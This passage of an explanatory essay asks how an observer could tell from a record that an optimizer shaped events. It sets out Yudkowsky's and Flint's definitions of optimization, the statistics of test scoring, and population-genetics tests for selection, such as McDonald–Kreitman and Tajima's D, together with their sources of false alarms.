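# Detecting the Marks of Optimization in a History of Events

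## What does it mean for an optimizer to have shaped events?

An optimizer is a process or agent that pushes outcomes towards a small set of states that rank high by some goal or criterion. Natural selection, an engineer, a chess program and a thermostat are all optimizers. Often an observer can see only the optimizer's effects, such as a genome, a machine or a run of events. Biologists face this problem when they ask whether natural selection or chance changed the genes of a population, as do biosecurity analysts when they ask whether somebody edited a genome in a laboratory. The literature on the general version, in which the observer knows neither the optimizer nor its goal, is thinner, and much of it consists of essays and arguments on internet forums.

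One of those arguments began under a paper about something else. On 16 December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, released "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, with a short notice, MIRI's *New report* (2014). The same day So8res (2014), in *New paper from MIRI*, announced it on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the comments there a user called Shmi asked whether an observer who has only the history of what happened could work out that a "decision-theoretic agent" had a hand in it, and by what signs. (Such an agent picks its actions by comparing the outcomes it expects from them.)

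Shmi wanted the easy version of the problem, in which the record is complete and fixed, like a video that the observer can wind back and forth, and the agent makes no effort to hide. The only restriction was that the observer could not rely on recognising things humans are known to make, such as spears or cars. Shmi also thought that agency must show up in retrospect, "otherwise it's no agency at all."

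Another user replied with two difficulties. First, an agent obeys the same laws as everything else in its world, so the observer can't search the record for impossible events, only for events that would be improbable without an agent. Second, to judge what is improbable without an agent, the observer must already know how the world behaves without one. The user called this circular, because telling the agentless cases from the others seems to require the detector one is trying to build.

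Knowledge of the agentless world can come from physics, from simulation, or from places where nobody has been, so "circular" is too strong a word. A geologist, for example, can work out how often a landslide leaves stones in a straight line without first knowing how to detect stonemasons. But the objection does show that a verdict of "agent" is only as good as the model of the agentless world behind it, and that model can require specific knowledge. Wolfram Science's *Recognizing artifacts* notes that it can take such knowledge to see that a regular crystal is not a carefully cut object. Knowing how crystals grow can also help us recognize a made object. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) imagined a grain of salt in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. The shape is simple, far simpler than a heap of mud, but it would be strong evidence of a maker to someone who knows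 that salt grows in cubes.

The second difficulty is harder to resolve. According to the reply, an agent leaves a trace only if it is strong enough to change its surroundings and wants them changed. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room that stays at 20 degrees anyway, the temperature record is the same as it would be without the thermostat, so no analysis of that record can reveal it. Shmi could answer that such a thermostat is not an agent, as was half-jokingly suggested in the reply, but this settles the matter by definition.

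A better remedy, also in the reply, is to disturb the system, for example by opening a window to see whether the heating comes on. Each disturbance that provokes no reaction rules out the agents that would have acted against it. An observer with only a record can't intervene, and has to hope that something disturbed the system during the period recorded.

The user who replied proposed a sign of their own, a small part of the environment that determines what happens to a large part. This would pick out a human operating a dam, but also a pebble that starts an avalanche, and the user offered it only as a rough screening test that would miss many agents. They added that a very capable agent might spread so widely that observers would mistake it for a law of nature. That would be a problem for proposals like the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's to test whether an environment is natural or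 engineered.

### Two definitions of optimization

Before anyone can look for optimization in a record, they need to know what would count as finding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave one answer six years before Shmi's question. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed to measure the strength of an optimizer by the smallness of the target it hits. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimizer's preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would do as well. Its logarithm to base 2, with the sign reversed, gives the strength in bits:

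optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a wall has sixteen switches, each on or off, which makes 65,536 possible settings. Somebody wants the first twelve on and does not care about the other four. Sixteen settings meet that goal, which is one in 4,096, or 12 bits. Each additional bit halves the target's share of the possibilities. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that makes up about one in a million of them.

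Counting works only when the outcomes are equally likely without an optimizer. Otherwise each outcome needs a weight, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses the probability it would have if there were no optimizer. For example, suppose a single lever behind the wall moves the first twelve switches together. Counting settings still gives 12 bits. But if the lever is as likely to be up as down, all twelve switches are on half the time, and the correct figure is 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, states these probabilities explicitly as a default distribution, which describes what one expects to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

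So Yudkowsky's measure requires two things in advance, a ranking of outcomes and a set of unoptimized probabilities. The second is the model of the agentless world again. The first is no easier to come by when the optimizer is hidden. If thirty tosses of a coin give some random-looking sequence, one can always say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and by that ranking the tosses score a full 30 bits. (This is the problem of arbitrary targets, which the researcher Alex Altair has also treated.)

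The measure also leaves out how the optimizer reached its target. Commenters on both essays objected that it ignores the number of attempts, which usually makes trying everything the "best" method. Yudkowsky's answer was to keep the measure but divide it by the resources used when the question is about intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization. This is a reasonable fix if the observer can see what resources were used, but an observer who has only the final setting of the switches cannot tell whether someone knew the answer or found it by trial and error.

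In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) focuses on the process, defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points, its "basin of attraction", to a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed along the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate x of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is zero at the answer. If someone overwrites the estimate in the middle of the run, the next steps correct the damage, and the program still ends at 1.41421356. Most software would crash or print a wrong answer if its data were changed this way. Builders working on a house also recover from interference. If someone removes a wall overnight, they put it back in the morning. Billiard balls in motion don't recover, because moving one of them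 changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

Flint's requirement that an optimizing system recover from disturbance resolves a puzzle from Daniel Filan about bottle caps. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and the inside of the bottle is a tiny share of all the places the water could be, so a definition based only on small targets might count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition does not, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in.

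Systems can pass Flint's test to different degrees. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom even if somebody pushes it, but it is a weak one because a small barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over the barrier. Many readers will object to calling the ball an optimizer at all. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, treats such cases as real but uninteresting optimization and agents as the interesting cases.

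Here the observer must know in advance the target set, roughly how wide the range of starting points is, and above all how the system responds to interference, but does not need a full ranking of outcomes. A record that contains no disturbance cannot show whether the system would have recovered from one.

The two definitions can give different results for the same object. Yudkowsky's standard example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms is a working car, so it scores an enormous number of bits on his measure. Yet a parked Corolla is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because if somebody scratches the door, the door stays scratched. The factory that built it, together with its workers, was an optimizing system. The ball in the valley passes Flint's test but scores close to nothing on Yudkowsky's measure once the unoptimized probabilities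 include gravity. Yudkowsky's measure is therefore the natural choice for a finished object, and Flint's definition is the natural choice for a process that somebody recorded while it ran.

Neither is generally accepted. According to the Dovetail page, no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and even a good one might not let anyone decide a given case in practice. A forum answer in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* also calls the exact boundary an open research question. It gives a rough rule close to Flint's, that a thing is more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting conditions and despite different obstacles.

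### Selection, design and an agent at work

"Something optimized this" can mean at least three things. The optimizer may have been mindless selection, in which favoured variants leave more copies than others and improvements accumulate over generations. It may have been a designer, possibly long gone, who foresaw a result and arranged the parts to get it. Or it may be an agent that is acting now and adjusting to what happens.

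A high score on Yudkowsky's measure rules out chance alone, but it does not show whether a designer or natural selection produced the result. He reports that popular audiences often object that his reasoning sounds like the creationist argument that nobody gets a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. He replies that the improbability is real, but that creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps the useful accidents and discards the rest.

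*Recognizing Intelligence* faced the same problem. Yudkowsky imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a machine with superconducting cables and perfectly meshed gears. He argued that he could recognise it as the work of an intelligence without knowing what it was for. Commenters agreed that the machine was optimized but disputed that this showed intelligence. One observed that evolution on Earth has already produced meshing gears, electricity generators and conductors without a mind. When the forum later reran the essay, a commenter in *Seq Rerun Recognizing Intelligence* compared the machine to a beehive or a beaver dam and suggested that if alien "bees" assembled such machines by instinct, the machines should all be rather similar. This is a sensible idea but a weak test, because car factories also make near-identical machines, and it can't help someone who has found only one.

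A single object can also have more than one optimizer behind it. In Flint's example of a tree, natural selection explains how a seed of that kind came to exist, but the particular tree drives its own growth towards full size, and will sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts it off at the base. Evidence for the role of natural selection comes from comparing many trees and their ancestors, while evidence for the tree's own role comes from cutting it and seeing whether it regrows.

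The categories also mix. Soares and Fallenstein mention a genetic algorithm that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, a program that breeds solutions by copying, varying and selecting them. It was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit, but the circuit it produced used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. People chose the goal, but blind selection found a solution that no designer had in mind.

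A more specific criterion for an agent acting now is whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", and gives the example of a mouse moving across ice to get cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting its choice to where the cheese is likely to be. A clockwork mouse on a fixed track would keep moving as before, however well it was designed. Applying the criterion requires changing how actions affect results, or finding a part of the record where something else changed this.

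A test can therefore work on one kind of optimizer and be useless on another. Disturbing a system will reveal that a thermostat is regulating temperature, but not that a parked car had a designer. Tests for selection usually need a population of things that copy themselves, so they are of little use when the only evidence is a single machine on an alien planet.

### How to score a test

We can use a few ideas from statistics to judge how far to trust any test. To illustrate them, suppose a jar holds a thousand coins, and a cheat has weighted some of them to land heads 80% of the time. We test a coin by tossing it ten times and flagging it if it lands heads at least eight times.

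The null model describes how the tosses would look if nobody had tampered with the coin. Here it is a fair coin, which gives eight or more heads in 5.5% of attempts. The test's specificity, the share of fair coins it correctly does not flag, is therefore 94.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of weighted coins it flags, is 68%, because a weighted coin gives eight or more heads that often.

The probability that a flagged coin is weighted also depends on the base rate, which is how common weighted coins are in the jar. If 10 of the thousand coins are weighted, the test will flag about 7 of them, along with about 54 of the 990 fair ones. Roughly one flagged coin in nine is therefore weighted, even though the test clears nearly 95% of the fair coins.

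The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Exactly eight heads has a probability of 30% with a weighted coin and 4.4% with a fair one, a ratio of about 7. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 7 to 99, or one chance in fifteen.

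This ratio differs from the improbability of the result under the null model, though Yudkowsky's measure makes the two easy to confuse. He wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score covers only half of the comparison. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, although chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, as the jar example shows. If the cheat uses only two-headed coins, then eight heads and two tails rule out a trick coin, however rarely a fair coin gives eight heads. An observer has to say what the optimizer would have done, as well as what chance would have done. In the limiting case of the contented thermostat, every temperature record is equally probable with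 or without the thermostat, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more temperature records will not change it.

The null model can also be wrong. Suppose ordinary wear has bent all the untampered coins so that they land heads 60% of the time. They then reach eight heads in 17% of attempts instead of 5.5%. The test flags about 166 untampered coins along with the 7 weighted ones, so only about one flagged coin in twenty-five is weighted. To avoid attributing the effects of wear to cheating, the test needs a baseline model, which is a null model that accounts for wear and every other ordinary process known to affect the coins.

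Cutting open a few hundred coins would show roughly how common loaded ones are, but nobody has a comparable sample of worlds or alien machines in which to count how many had an optimizer behind them. The base rate for a hidden optimizer of unknown kind is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, and two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can still reach opposite conclusions if they assume different base rates.

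## How do biologists tell selection from drift?

Population geneticists have an advantage over most people who look for a hidden optimizer, because they know in some detail what would happen without one. Organisms pass on copies of their DNA, and luck plays a large part in which copies reach the next generation. Many genes exist in several versions, called alleles. If a storm happens to kill most of the plants that carry one allele, that allele becomes rarer even though it did not harm the plants. Drift is the accumulated effect of such accidents. To show that selection also played a role, a biologist has to find a pattern that drift alone would rarely produce.

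### Drift as repeated sampling

The standard model of drift is the Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It describes a population of N individuals that each carry two copies of a gene, so there are 2N copies in all. As *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* explains, the next generation is a random sample of the present one. Draw a copy, note which allele it is, put it back, and repeat until there are 2N new copies. If i of the present copies are allele A, the probability that j of the new ones are A is

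P(j) = C(2N, j) × (i/2N)^j × (1 − i/2N)^(2N − j)

where C(2N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of 2N.

Suppose 50 individuals carry 100 copies of a gene, and 50 of those copies are allele A. The chance that the next generation also has exactly 50 is only 8%, and the frequency of A typically changes by about 5 percentage points. In a population of 500,000 individuals, the typical change is a twentieth of a percentage point. Drift is therefore much stronger in small populations. Each generation starts from wherever the last one ended, so the frequency wanders until A either disappears or becomes "fixed", meaning every copy is A. A neutral allele, one that neither helps nor harms its carriers, has a chance of eventual fixation equal to its present frequency. For a new mutation in a population of N individuals, that chance is one in 2N.

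*Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* models selection as a bias in the draw. If A gives a 10% advantage, then in the population of 100 copies each draw picks A with probability 55/105, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This 2.4-point bias is about half the size of an ordinary chance step, so nobody could detect it from one generation. But it always favors A, while chance steps partly cancel out, so it becomes easier to detect over many generations. A beneficial mutation still has a substantial chance of disappearing, even from an extremely large population, as Fisher showed in a 1922 paper that *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* discusses.

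No real population has a constant size, random mating and generations that never overlap, as the model assumes. But according to *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila*, an enormous variety of neutral models produce the same kind of variance in allele frequencies, so the null model doesn't depend on exactly how individuals breed. It still depends on population size, which biologists often don't know.

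### Kimura's neutral theory

For much of the twentieth century, most biologists agreed with Fisher that drift had only a minor role in evolution. But in 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the changes in DNA and proteins that spread through a species are neutral and spread by drift. Many mutations can still be harmful under this theory. Nielsen (2005) explains in *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* that neutral models usually include mutations so harmful that the population loses them immediately, leaving only neutral variants for biologists to observe.

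The theory predicts how fast neutral differences between species build up. Let μ be the rate of neutral mutations per gene copy per generation. A population with 2N copies then gains 2Nμ new neutral mutations each generation, and each has a chance of 1/(2N) of becoming fixed. Multiplying the two gives μ, so neutral differences build up at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. Variation within a species also rises with the mutation rate, but it depends on population size as well. According to the *HKA manual*, which accompanies a program for such tests, the most basic prediction of the neutral model is that variation within species and differences between species should both be proportional to the neutral mutation rate. If a stretch of DNA has a lot of variation within species but few differences between them, or the reverse, something besides neutral drift has probably affected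 it.

The null model can be useful even if Kimura was wrong about how common neutral changes are. In the earlier example of the jar of coins, the tester would have needed to know how a fair coin behaves even if most of the coins had been weighted. Booker, Jackson and Keightley (2017), in *Detecting positive selection in the genome*, report that selection now appears pervasive in many genomes, and that researchers now ask how frequent and how strong it is rather than whether it is present. Researchers still measure selection as a departure from neutral expectations.

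### The McDonald–Kreitman test

Cells read a gene's DNA in groups of three letters, and each group specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Several groups specify the same amino acid, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged. Biologists call these synonymous mutations. Replacement (or nonsynonymous) mutations swap one amino acid for another. Selection acts mainly on what proteins do, so synonymous mutations should be close to neutral.

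McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*, built a test on this contrast. They compared the Adh gene, which codes for the enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase, in three species of fruit fly. They sorted the variable sites into replacement and synonymous sites. They also separated polymorphisms, where individuals of the same species differ, from fixed differences, where each species is uniform but the species differ.

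| | Fixed differences between species | Polymorphisms within species |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |

If every variant in the table is neutral, the ratio of replacement to synonymous variants should be the same in both columns. Replacement mutations may well be scarcer than synonymous ones because many of them ruin the protein, but the prediction still holds. If nine out of ten replacement mutations are lethal, for example, this removes nine-tenths of them from both the polymorphisms and the fixed differences, so the two ratios remain equal.

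The two ratios differ in the Adh data. The fixed differences include 0.41 replacements for each synonymous change, while the polymorphisms include only 0.05. The original paper reported P = 0.006, meaning that counts at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand if the true ratios were equal. McDonald later wrote, in a handbook page on *Fisher's exact test of independence*, that the paper's statistical method was "a little embarrassing in retrospect" for such small numbers. Fisher's test, which is more suitable, gives about 0.007, so the conclusion stands.

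The excess is among the fixed replacements, where beneficial mutations should show up. A strongly favoured mutation spreads fast, so a biologist who samples the population will rarely catch it while only some individuals have it. Once fixed, it remains as a difference between species. Beneficial mutations therefore add to the 7 fixed replacements and hardly at all to the 2 that still vary within species.

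The table also gives an estimate of how many of the seven replacements were adaptive. Among polymorphisms, which serve as the neutral guide, there are 2 replacements for every 42 synonymous changes. At that rate, 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with 17 × 2/42, or about 0.8, replacements. The flies have 7, which leaves about 6.2 that drift does not account for. As a share of the total, usually written α, that is

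α = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) ≈ 0.88

α is 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps), where D is the number of fixed differences, P is the number of polymorphisms, and n and s denote replacement and synonymous changes.

The 88% figure is imprecise because it rests on just two replacement polymorphisms. With four, α would have been 77%. The figure also doesn't show which of the seven changes were adaptive or when they happened. Researchers get steadier estimates by pooling many genes. Booker and colleagues report that early studies of fruit flies often put α at up to about 40% and that estimates for humans were generally much lower. A later study by Galtier of 44 pairs of animal species found an average above 50%. If that is right, most amino acid changes in many species were adaptive, which would be a serious problem for Kimura's theory as a description of evolution. Slightly harmful mutations bias α downward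 because they can persist as polymorphisms but rarely become fixed, so they raise Pn with little effect on Dn.

*Detecting selection on nucleotide polymorphisms* (Holsinger 2023) recounts earlier studies of Adh that found signs of other kinds of selection. In 1983 Kreitman sequenced eleven copies of the gene from one species. Given the number of sites that varied, he should have found nine or ten that altered the protein, but he found only one. Selection had presumably removed most of the others because they were harmful.

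In 1986 Kreitman and Aguadé compared the gene with the DNA on either side of it. In the region containing the gene, 14 sites varied within the species, where they expected about 11, but only 48 differed from a neighbouring species, where they expected about 77. A lower mutation rate could explain the shortage of differences between the species, but it should also have reduced the variation within the species. A likely explanation is balancing selection, which keeps two or more alleles in circulation for far longer than drift would. In people, it maintains a sickle-cell allele where malaria is common, because people with one copy do better than people with two copies or none. Kreitman and Hudson later found that the excess variation in the flies peaks around the one site that alters the protein.

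### Tajima's D

The McDonald–Kreitman test requires sequences from a second species and largely misses recent events. Nielsen explains that when a beneficial mutation has just spread, it affects nearby synonymous and replacement variants in much the same way, so their ratio does not reveal it. Fumio Tajima's 1989 statistic needs sequences from only one species and depends on how common the variants are. Tajima's paper had received more than 15,000 citations by October 2023, according to Holsinger.

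*Statistical analysis of DNA polymorphism* (Tajima, 1993) describes two simple ways to measure how much DNA varies in a sample. One is to count the sites at which any of the sequences differ, usually called S. The other is to average the number of differences between two sequences over all possible pairs, which gives π. A variant that only one individual carries adds one to S but very little to π, because most pairs don't include that individual.

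Under the null model, π has an expected value of 4Nμ. The expected value of S is larger, because a bigger sample turns up more rare variants, but dividing S by a = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of sequences, brings it down to 4Nμ as well. So the two estimates should agree apart from chance. Tajima's D is the difference between them, scaled by how much that difference usually varies:

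D = (π − S/a) ÷ (standard deviation of π − S/a)

In a sample of ten sequences with 14 variable sites, a is about 2.83 and S/a is about 4.9. If only one sequence has the unusual letter at each site, each site separates 9 of the 45 possible pairs, so π is 14 × 9/45 = 2.8 and D is about −2.0. If every site instead splits the sample five against five, each separates 25 pairs, so π is about 7.8 and D is about +2.6. As a rough guide, values of D above 2 or below −2 are unusual under the null model.

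A negative D therefore means too many rare variants. This is expected soon after a selective sweep, in which a beneficial mutation spreads through the population and removes most of the variation around it. Mutations that have arisen since then have not had time to become common. Selection against mildly harmful mutations also makes D negative, by keeping them rare. A positive D means too many variants at middling frequencies, which is typical of balancing selection.

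The sign of D does not prove selection, because D also tends to be negative in a population that has grown and positive in one that has recently shrunk. Researchers therefore also use D to look for changes in population size. For example, *Demographic history of the Jomon people* applies it to non-coding DNA to study a prehistoric Japanese population.

### The frequency increment test

Both of these tests use DNA collected at one time to reconstruct the past. In a laboratory experiment, or with enough ancient DNA, biologists can instead measure an allele's frequency at several points in time. Even then, a large change may mean either that the allele is under selection or that the population is so small that drift alone moves frequencies that far.

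An earlier method compared how well models with and without selection fitted the data. In *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013), Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin found that, with realistic numbers of samples, this method could wrongly reject drift up to 50 times as often as intended. They proposed the frequency increment test, which does not require the population size.

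The test begins by putting all the changes on a common scale. Drift moves an allele further when both alleles are common than when one is rare, and further over a long interval than over a short one. So each change is divided by a factor that allows for both:

Y = (change in frequency) ÷ √(2f(1 − f)Δt)

where f is the earlier of the two frequencies and Δt is the time between them, in generations. Under drift alone, and as long as the allele is neither very rare nor nearly fixed, the values of Y are approximately normally distributed around zero. Their spread depends on the unknown population size, but the statistician's ordinary t-test is made for exactly this case, a set of normal values whose spread has to be estimated from the values themselves. Selection shifts their average away from zero.

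Suppose an allele has frequencies of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.70 in five successive generations.

| Step | Change | √(2f(1 − f)) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.707 | 0.0707 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.0711 |
| 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.0577 |
| 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.679 | 0.0884 |

The four values of Y average 0.0720, with a standard deviation of 0.0126. The t statistic is the average divided by the standard deviation over the square root of the number of values:

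t = 0.0720 ÷ (0.0126/√4) ≈ 11.4

With four values there are 3 degrees of freedom, and drift would give a t at least this far from zero about 1.4 times in a thousand. Another allele that goes from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.70 starts and finishes at the same frequencies, but its t is only about 0.8, and drift would give a t at least that far from zero about half the time. The large swings suggest a small population, in which a rise of 20 points is not unusual. The steps in the steady series barely vary, which suggests weak drift, and weak drift would not have carried the allele so far in one direction.

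This is also why two measurements are not enough. They give only one value of Y, so they can't show how much Y varies. If selection is very strong, the allele can become fixed between one sample and the next, and the rest of the record contains no information. If selection is very weak, its effect is too small to distinguish from the noise. Feder and colleagues calculated that for an allele that starts at a frequency of one half, a record of 100 generations is best suited to detecting advantages of around 3%, and a record of 1,000 generations to advantages of around 0.3%. They argue that any test based on such records will have this limitation. Better statistics can still help near the limits of the detectable range. *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model* (Guerrero Montero and Blythe, 2023) describes a method that remains reliable under strong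 selection and when an allele is close to extinction, where earlier approaches failed.

The frequency increment test has had mixed results on real organisms. Feder and colleagues applied it to viruses that had evolved at rising temperatures, and it detected selection on only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial. This is not surprising, because each measurement came from ten or fewer viruses. They also applied it to three yeast mutations that were probably all beneficial, since mutations in the same genes had spread independently in several populations. It detected selection on two of them. But this result comes from selected parts of each record, where they had found the test worked best, so it is a generous measure of the test's performance.

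A larger yeast experiment is more convincing. The researchers let hundreds of populations evolve for 500 generations, then competed each one against a standard strain. They measured each contest only twice, but ran it at least three times and used the repeats in place of additional time points. At the usual 5% threshold, the test detected selection in about 34% of the populations that had regularly been cut to about 1,000 cells. It detected selection in every population whose smallest size was 10,000 or more. This fits the theory that large populations adapt faster because they produce more beneficial mutations and lose fewer of them to drift.

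When researchers can follow many sites at once, they can also look for changes that continue in the same direction. Under pure drift, the direction in which an allele's frequency moves in one generation doesn't predict its direction in the next. Selection tends to push the frequency the same way repeatedly, so successive changes become correlated. Holsinger describes how Buffalo and Coop used this correlation to estimate that selection caused between 17% and 37% of the changes in allele frequency in a ten-generation experiment at high temperature. The frequency increment test needs only a series of frequencies, and linguists have tried it on competing forms of words, as in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018).

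### Long shared stretches of DNA

A recent sweep also leaves a trace in the DNA around the favored mutation. A new mutation arises on one chromosome, so at first everyone who inherits it also inherits the DNA around it. Over the generations, recombination, the swapping of segments between paired chromosomes when an organism makes eggs or sperm, replaces more and more of that DNA. A neutral mutation usually takes a long time to become common, and by then only a short piece of the original chromosome is left on either side. If an allele is common and its carriers still share a long identical stretch of DNA around it, it probably spread too quickly for drift to explain.

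Cheng and Steinrücken (2024), in *Population Genomic Scans for Natural Selection and Demography*, review several statistics that measure this. One is extended haplotype homozygosity, which measures how similar the carriers of an allele remain at increasing distances from it. The integrated haplotype score adds up this similarity over distance and compares the newer allele with the older one at the same site. The trace is fainter if the allele was already on several different chromosomes when it became useful, because several stretches of DNA then spread with it. Recombination also keeps eroding the trace after the sweep ends.

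### Why these tests work

Biologists largely avoid the circularity that worried the forum user who replied to Shmi, because they know how DNA is copied. They don't need a confirmed case of selection to calculate or simulate what copying does when no variant has an advantage.

Biologists can also observe the same process many times by looking at many sites. A single allele's rise from 50% to 70% is weak evidence of selection, but the Adh table contains 68 varying sites, and a genome contains millions. Holsinger gives the example of the HapMap project, which recorded about 3.2 million variable sites in people from four populations. If all the sites were neutral, the populations should differ by about the same amount at each, allowing for chance. Holsinger and colleagues found a number of sites on chromosome 7 where the populations differed much more than that. This kind of search works only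 if selection is the exception, because selected sites would not stand out if selection affected most of the genome.

Genetics differs from other fields mainly because its record often includes an unselected comparison. Holsinger calls synonymous sites an "internal control". Synonymous and replacement sites lie side by side in the same genes, so they have been through the same famines, migrations and changes in mutation rate. For this reason, Nielsen considers the McDonald–Kreitman test robust to any assumption about population history. Tajima's D, calculated for one gene, lacks this control, so population history can affect its result.

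The same idea can improve the frequency increment test, which in its basic form uses only one site. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, divides each change at the site of interest by the typical change at neutral sites elsewhere in the genome over the same interval. Population size affects both equally, so it cancels out, even if it varies between intervals. In simulations of populations that grew rapidly or temporarily shrank, this version wrongly reported selection about 5% of the time at a 5% threshold, as it should. With five or more neutral sites, it also detected real selection better than the original test.

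An internal control depends on its sites being neutral, and synonymous sites are not always neutral. Some species favour one codon for an amino acid over another, which Booker and colleagues point out makes α too high. Nishino's version tolerates some selection at the reference sites. In simulations, such selection made false positives rarer and did not reduce the test's power as long as it was at most half as strong as selection at the site of interest.

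## What makes selection tests go wrong?

A test for selection can only show that DNA differs from what the neutral model predicts. Selection is one possible reason, but the basic model also assumes a constant population size, an even mutation rate and no mildly harmful mutations. If any of these assumptions is false, the test may indicate selection that never happened. Tests also miss real selection, because it often leaves a trace too faint to detect.

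### How false alarms arise

A population bottleneck, a period when a population's numbers fall very low, can leave parts of the genome looking as they would after a selective sweep. Every later copy of a gene descends from the few that got through the bottleneck. In some parts of the genome, all the later copies descend from just one of these, so there is almost no variation apart from a few recent, rare mutations. In other parts, two or more old copies got through, and much of the old variation survives.

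Bottlenecks and sweeps can be hard to tell apart, even though a bottleneck affects the whole genome and a sweep affects only one region. After a bottleneck, chance makes some regions look very different from others. *A whole-genome scan for evidence of positive and balancing selection in aye-ayes* (Soni, Terbot and colleagues, 2025) explains that test results then scatter so widely across the genome that some regions seem to have a history of their own.

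Harmful mutations can also cause false alarms. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes neutral variants on the same stretch of chromosome, an effect called background selection. This lowers diversity in and around genes and leaves an excess of rare variants, because many lineages die out before their variants can become common. A researcher who doesn't allow for it may infer a sweep or population growth that never took place. Selection is acting in these cases, but it preserves the gene's existing function rather than spreading a new variant.

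Population history can bias the McDonald–Kreitman test if some replacement mutations are slightly harmful. If all the variants are neutral, it should not, because the test compares sites that lie side by side. Suppose that for every 100 synonymous mutations, a gene acquires 20 neutral replacement mutations and 20 slightly harmful ones. While the population is small, drift overwhelms the slight harm and all 40 behave as if neutral, so fixed differences build up in a ratio of 40 to 100. When the population grows, selection becomes effective enough to keep the harmful mutations out, and the ratio for variation within the species falls to 20 to 100. The formula then gives α = 1 − (100 × 20)/(40 × 100) = 0.5, which would mean that half of the fixed replacements were adaptive, although none was beneficial.

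The biologist Austin Hughes argued in 2007 that many claims of positive selection (selection for beneficial variants) had not ruled out histories of this kind. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, likewise argue that the removal of harmful mutations confounds the signals of positive selection. Slightly harmful mutations can make the estimate of α too low if they persist as variation within a species, or too high if they became fixed because the population was once smaller.

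In many plants, viruses and sea animals, one individual can leave an enormous number of offspring. Johri, Aquadro and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for improving statistical inference in population genomics*, simulated populations without selection in which the offspring of one individual replaced 5% or 10% of the population every generation. When they fitted a model of selective sweeps to the results, it wrongly indicated frequent, strong sweeps, because a lucky parent and a beneficial mutation both cause many copies of a gene to descend from one ancestor within a short time.

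Tests based on long shared stretches of DNA also depend on the assumed rate of recombination. For example, an early study of CCR5-Δ32, an allele that makes people with two copies resistant to HIV-1, dated its rise to medieval times and suggested that it had protected people from the Black Death. Better maps of recombination moved the date back to more than 5,000 years ago, and the evidence of selection was no longer significant. The allele may still have been under selection, but much earlier than medieval times. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) found that selection raised its frequency from about 2% to 8% between roughly 6,000 and 2,000 years ago.

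### Wrong models that fit

Johri and colleagues also showed how little a good fit can prove. They simulated a stretch of about 99,000 DNA letters, with 33 genes arranged much as in a fruit fly, under three histories, and drew samples of 100 copies from each. Selection removed harmful mutations in all three, and the first included nothing else. In the second, beneficial mutations also swept through the population and made up about 35% of the mutations that became fixed. The third added a bottleneck, in which the population fell to 1% of its size for 100 generations.

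They then fitted two models to each history, both wrong. One had no selection, only a change in population size. The other had a constant population size and beneficial mutations but no harmful ones. To fit each model, they ran it with many settings and kept the 5% of runs that came closest to the data on a range of statistics, including Tajima's D.

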